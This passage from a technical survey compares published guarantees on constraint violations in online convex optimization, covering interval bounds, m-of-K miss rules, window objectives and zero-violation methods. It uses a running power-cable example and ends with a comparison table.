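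violation in I ≤ GD·(√|I| + |I|/λ), approximately.

For windows of up to λ² rounds, this is at most 2GD√|I|.

With a million rounds, a designer who sets λ = T^(1/4), or about 32, gets a guarantee that covers windows of up to 1,000 rounds. If M = GD, it permits runs of about four full violations, or more once the logarithms are included. In exchange for this much shorter worst burst, the bounds on regret and total violation both rise to order T^(3/4), about 32,000·GD each.

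#### Published results for violations

*Projection-Free Online Convex Optimization with Time-Varying Constraints* (Garber and Kretzu, 2024) bounds the cumulative violation in every interval by order T^(7/8). The bound for an interval requires only an action that satisfies the constraints throughout that interval, so it can apply even if no action is safe for the whole run. However, the bound does not shrink with the interval. For a million rounds it is about 178,000·GD, ignoring constants, so when M = GD it does not limit violations in windows shorter than about 178,000 rounds.

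Their algorithm also keeps each action for a block of √T rounds to save computing time. In a million-round run, each block lasts 1,000 seconds, so if the cable's limit drops at the start of a block, the cable can be overloaded for that long before the controller reacts. The method suits problems such as routing traffic through a network, where the flow must be valid in every round but may briefly exceed the capacity of a link.

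*Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints* (Bechavod, Lu and Roth, 2025) gives a bound that does shrink with the window. A forecaster predicts an unknown state, such as the cable's limit, and the learner picks the best action that is safe according to the forecast. The forecaster corrects its errors separately for each action and each named subset of rounds. For example, the forecasts must be right on average among the rounds in which the learner sends 7 megawatts. Since the learner picks only actions that are forecast to be safe, its total violation must stay small.

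The bound depends on the number of subsets only through its logarithm, so the subsets can include every interval of the run. With high probability, the net violation in each interval I is then at most of order √|I|, up to logarithms. This requires some action that satisfies the constraints throughout the interval with a margin of |I|^(−1/4). For an interval of 10,000 rounds, the margin is 0.1, with constraint values between −1 and 1. A variant that doesn't require the margin has a weaker bound, of order T^(2/3).

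The constants are large. With ten possible loads, a million rounds and a failure probability of 1%, the formula falls below the trivial limit of 1 per round only for intervals longer than about 75,000 rounds (21 hours on the cable), even if we ignore its hidden constant.

Bechavod and colleagues bound the net violation, but because they bound it over intervals, the guarantee still limits unbroken runs of violations. A run of full violations has no slack to cancel them, so it can't last longer than (C/M)² rounds. However, the guarantee permits constraint values that alternate between −1 and +1 forever, as in Aggarwal's example. That may be acceptable for a cable that takes minutes to heat up, but not for a constraint that must hold at every moment, such as a minimum distance between two aircraft.

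#### Windows that restrict only the comparison

Some papers use windows to define what the learner competes against. *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints* (Braverman, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner with a fixed budget who can't know whether to spend it now or save it for better opportunities. The paper compares the learner with strategies that spread their spending evenly over windows of w rounds. Regret is of order T/√w + √(wT), which is smallest when w = √T, giving regret of order T^(3/4).

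In a 2019 result, Nikolaos Liakopoulos and colleagues require the comparison action to satisfy the summed constraint in every window of K rounds. For windows of 1,000 rounds in a run of a million, the bounds on regret and violation are both about 100,000, ignoring constants. Restricting the comparison action in this way makes low regret possible, but the learner's violations may still all occur in one burst.

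### At most m misses in any K rounds

Engineers of real-time systems often count missed deadlines within a window. In 2001, Guillem Bernat, Alan Burns and Albert Llamosí proposed requirements such as "at most m misses in any K consecutive deadlines" for systems that can tolerate occasional misses. A motor controller may work well if it misses one update in 20 but fail if it misses five in a row.

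If m is smaller than K, such a requirement limits any run of misses to m, but the total can still grow in proportion to T. With m = 1 and K = 1,000, a million rounds can contain 1,000 misses, which must be at least 1,000 rounds apart. A √T bound with C = M permits the same number of full violations without requiring that spacing.

If the designer knows an action that is always safe, a supervisor can enforce this rule on any learner. For example, it could cut the cable's load to zero for an hour after every overload of 1 megawatt or more, so that no hour contains two of them. The controller that never exceeds the lowest limit seen so far can have at most ten such overloads in total, so the supervisor would turn the cable off for at most ten hours. For a learner with only a √T bound, the total violation can reach 10,000 megawatt-seconds in 12 days. That allows 10,000 such overloads, so the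 supervisor could keep the cable off almost the whole time.

In 2013, Krishnendu Chatterjee and colleagues introduced window mean-payoff objectives in formal verification, where researchers prove properties of systems from mathematical models. These objectives replace a condition on the long-run average with a requirement that the average, measured from every point in the run, reach its target within a fixed number of rounds, ℓ. For a constraint, slack must therefore make up for each violation within ℓ rounds. If the largest slack S equals M, a burst of full violations can last at most ℓ/2 rounds. To guarantee this, the designer needs a model of everything the environment can do.

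### No violation in any round

Hutchinson and Alizadeh achieve zero violation in every round and regret of order √T when the constraint is fixed. After each action, the learner sees only the constraint's value and slope at that action. It takes a step to lower the loss, then a "Polyak feasibility step", in which it approximates the constraint as linear and moves just far enough to satisfy the approximation with a margin of order 1/√T. The loss steps can push the action past this tightened limit, but the margin is large enough that the action still satisfies the original constraint.

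The designer has to know a starting action that satisfies the constraint with this margin. The settings also depend on the horizon, how steep the loss and constraint can be, and how flat the constraint can be near its boundary.

Without a safe start, violations can occur only in an initial period of order log T rounds. With the constants of Hutchinson and Alizadeh's test problem, this period is about 37 rounds in a run of a million. With a safe start, the regret bound is about 10√T, seven times the bound for exact projection. In Hutchinson and Alizadeh's simulations, the algorithm had no violations but higher regret than an older multiplier method, because it approached the boundary cautiously.

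Zhang's *Data-Dependent Regret and Polyak Corrections for Constrained Online Convex Optimization* (2026) keeps the per-round guarantee and adapts the step size to the slopes seen so far. The refined regret bounds were 38–43% lower in experiments.

When the constraint changes, the designer needs to know how fast it can tighten. If the cable's limit never falls by more than 0.01 megawatts per second, a controller that starts safely and stays 0.01 megawatts below the last reading never overloads the cable. If a fault can lower the limit from 8 megawatts to 2 in one second, the margin has to be 6 megawatts, and most of the cable's capacity goes unused.

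### Comparison

The table assumes a million rounds, C = M and constants of 1, and ignores logarithms.

| Guarantee | Longest run of full violations | When the run can occur | Requirements and costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of at most M√T | 1,000 rounds | At any time | An action that is safe in all rounds |
| The same, with slow movement | 500 rounds | After a build-up of 1,000 rounds | Fixed constraint and safe start |
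| Constant total M, with slow movement | None, peak of 0.045·M | – | Fixed constraint and safe start |
| Sum of squares of at most M²√T | 1,000 rounds | At any time | Fixed constraint |
| Limit of order T^(−1/6) on each round | None, peak of 0.1·M | – | Fixed, smooth constraint and nearly safe start |
| Uniform-PAC with at most M²/ε² violations above ε | 1 round in the whole run | At any time | May fail with probability δ |
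| Uniform last-iterate guarantee of M/√t | 1 round | Only at the start | Unchanging options; may fail with probability δ |
| At most M√\|I\| in every interval | 1 round, but it can recur | At any time | Safe action in each interval; higher regret and total in the penalty method |
| At most m violations in any K rounds | m rounds, but they can recur | At any time | Known safe action; lost output after each violation |
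| Projection when the constraint changes by at most s per round | None, peak of s | – | Full view of each constraint, safe start and a reliable value of s |
| No violation in any round | None | – | Safe start and either a fixed constraint or a margin for the fastest change |
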